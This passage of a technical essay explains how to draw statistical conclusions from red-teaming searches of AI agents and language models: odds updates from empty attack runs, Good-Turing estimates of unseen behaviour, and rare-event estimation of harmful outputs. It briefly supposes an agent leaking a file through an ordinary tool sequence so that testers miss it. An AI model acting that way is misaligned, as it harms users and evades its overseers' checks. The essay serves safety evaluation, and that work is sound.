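If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, one empty run reduces the odds that the system is unsafe to a ninth of their previous value. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 harmless answers to provide equally strong evidence that the harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But if q₁ and q₀ are both 0.9, the attack succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe systems, so an empty run provides no evidence.

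Testers can use the experiment with planted failures to estimate q₁ for each kind of failure. If the colony finds deep failures in 64% of runs, and careful re-checks remove all false finds so that q₀ is zero, an empty run multiplies the odds that a deep failure exists by 0.36. For an isolated failure that the colony finds in one run in 10,000, the factor is 0.9999, so an empty run is almost no evidence against it.

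More empty runs don't always add much evidence. If each run has a 64% chance of finding any given deep failure, three empty runs reduce the odds that one exists to about 5% of their original value. But if the colony finds the same 64% of deep failures in every run, the odds stay at 36% of their original value after any number of empty runs. Several runs on each planted location would show which case is closer to the truth. The calculation assumes that real failures are about as hard to find as the planted ones, which the tester cannot fully verify.

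### Estimating undiscovered behaviour

A tester can also use the behaviours that appeared to estimate how many remain unseen. *STADS* (2018) treats software testing as a survey of species, in which each part of a program that an input reaches is a species. The method uses the Good-Turing estimator, which The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* explains.

The estimator divides the number of behaviours seen exactly once by the number of runs. For example, a tester might sort the email agent's runs by the sequence of tools it calls. If 50 sequences appear exactly once in 10,000 random runs, the next run has about a 0.5% chance of showing a new one. This is because each of those 50 runs, and no other, would have shown a new sequence if it had come after all the rest.

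The chance of a new failure is at most the chance of a new behaviour if every undiscovered failure would show up as a new behaviour. This assumption can be wrong for an AI agent, which might leak a file using the same sequence of tools it normally uses to send harmless files. The estimator would not count that leak as a new behaviour.

The estimate can also be much too high when one run reveals many new behaviours at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which the hundredth run enters a new part of a program and raises the number of parts seen only once from 4 to 1,021. Good-Turing then gives 10.21, but a probability cannot exceed 1. They instead count the runs that contain at least one such part, which gives 3/100. On eight real programs, the median error of their method was about a fifth of the Good-Turing error.

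Guided search causes a further problem because its choice of inputs changes over time. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that estimators designed for random fuzzing substantially underestimate the remaining risk of a guided search, because the search becomes more likely to find a particular error as it runs. A tester who stops when the estimate looks low enough might have to search orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk is that low.

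Researchers have developed estimators for guided fuzzing, but these can still be very inaccurate. In tests by Lee and Böhme, one was at least 100 times too low on every program and about 2,600 times too low on average. Two others were between 10 and 100 times too high on average. Attanayake and colleagues plan to test a proposal that estimates become reliable once the number of program parts that have appeared exactly once equals the number that have appeared exactly twice.

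The ordinary estimate can also mislead when an ant colony has converged, because the ants keep rebuilding similar scenarios. Hardly any behaviour then appears only once, so the estimate approaches zero. A near-zero estimate may correctly predict that the next ant will find nothing new, but it doesn't show that nothing is left to find. The tester should calculate the estimate from the reserved uniform ants alone.

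### Estimating rare behaviours of language models

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27.1%.

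Some of this increase may come from errors by the judge. Even if it wrongly flagged only one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one of 10,000 answers for 63% of completely safe requests. Such errors are plausible because the same judge selected the answers for *A Coin Flip for Safety*, where human readers rejected many of its decisions.

Angell and colleagues also developed a faster way to estimate these probabilities. They change the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then weight each harmful answer to correct for this, much as Uesato and colleagues did with their failure predictor. For example, an answer with a probability of one in a million under the original model and one in 1,000 under the changed model gets a weight of 0.001. The method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling and can estimate probabilities of around one in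 10,000 from 500 samples.

Ant colonies can use the same correction, but it gives an estimate of zero when the search finds no failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports this problem in searches over text for events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The searches often found no input that triggered the event, so the estimated probability was zero.

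Multilevel splitting estimates the probability of a rare event by dividing it into a series of more likely steps. It keeps the samples that score above a first threshold, generates variations of them, raises the threshold and repeats. If a tenth of the samples pass at each of six thresholds, the estimated probability is one in a million. Parulekar and Liu use this method on the internal activity of small language models. A tester could use it on scenarios with a graded failure score, but not on an isolated failure.

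Parulekar and Liu also found that the best estimator depends on which errors matter more. When underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, their method did better on two of three models and nearly tied on the third. A rival that tended to overestimate could do better when underestimates counted much more, as they might in a test for catastrophic failures.

A guided search can prove that a failure rate is at least a certain size. Nazeri and colleagues search the tree of possible answers to a prompt and add up the probabilities of the different harmful answers they find. However biased the search is, this total cannot exceed the true probability of harm, provided the judge labels those answers correctly. An ant colony could do the same by adding up how often each confirmed failing scenario occurs in use, if the tester knows those frequencies. This method gives no upper limit on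 the failure rate, so an empty search does not show that failures are rare.

Forecasting can extend a small test to a larger number of queries. Jones and colleagues measure each query's probability of producing the unwanted behaviour, then use the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest in a much larger set. They forecast the risk for 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that both sets of queries come from the same source. Pheromone-guided queries would break this assumption, so the forecast should use queries drawn the same way as those expected in deployment.
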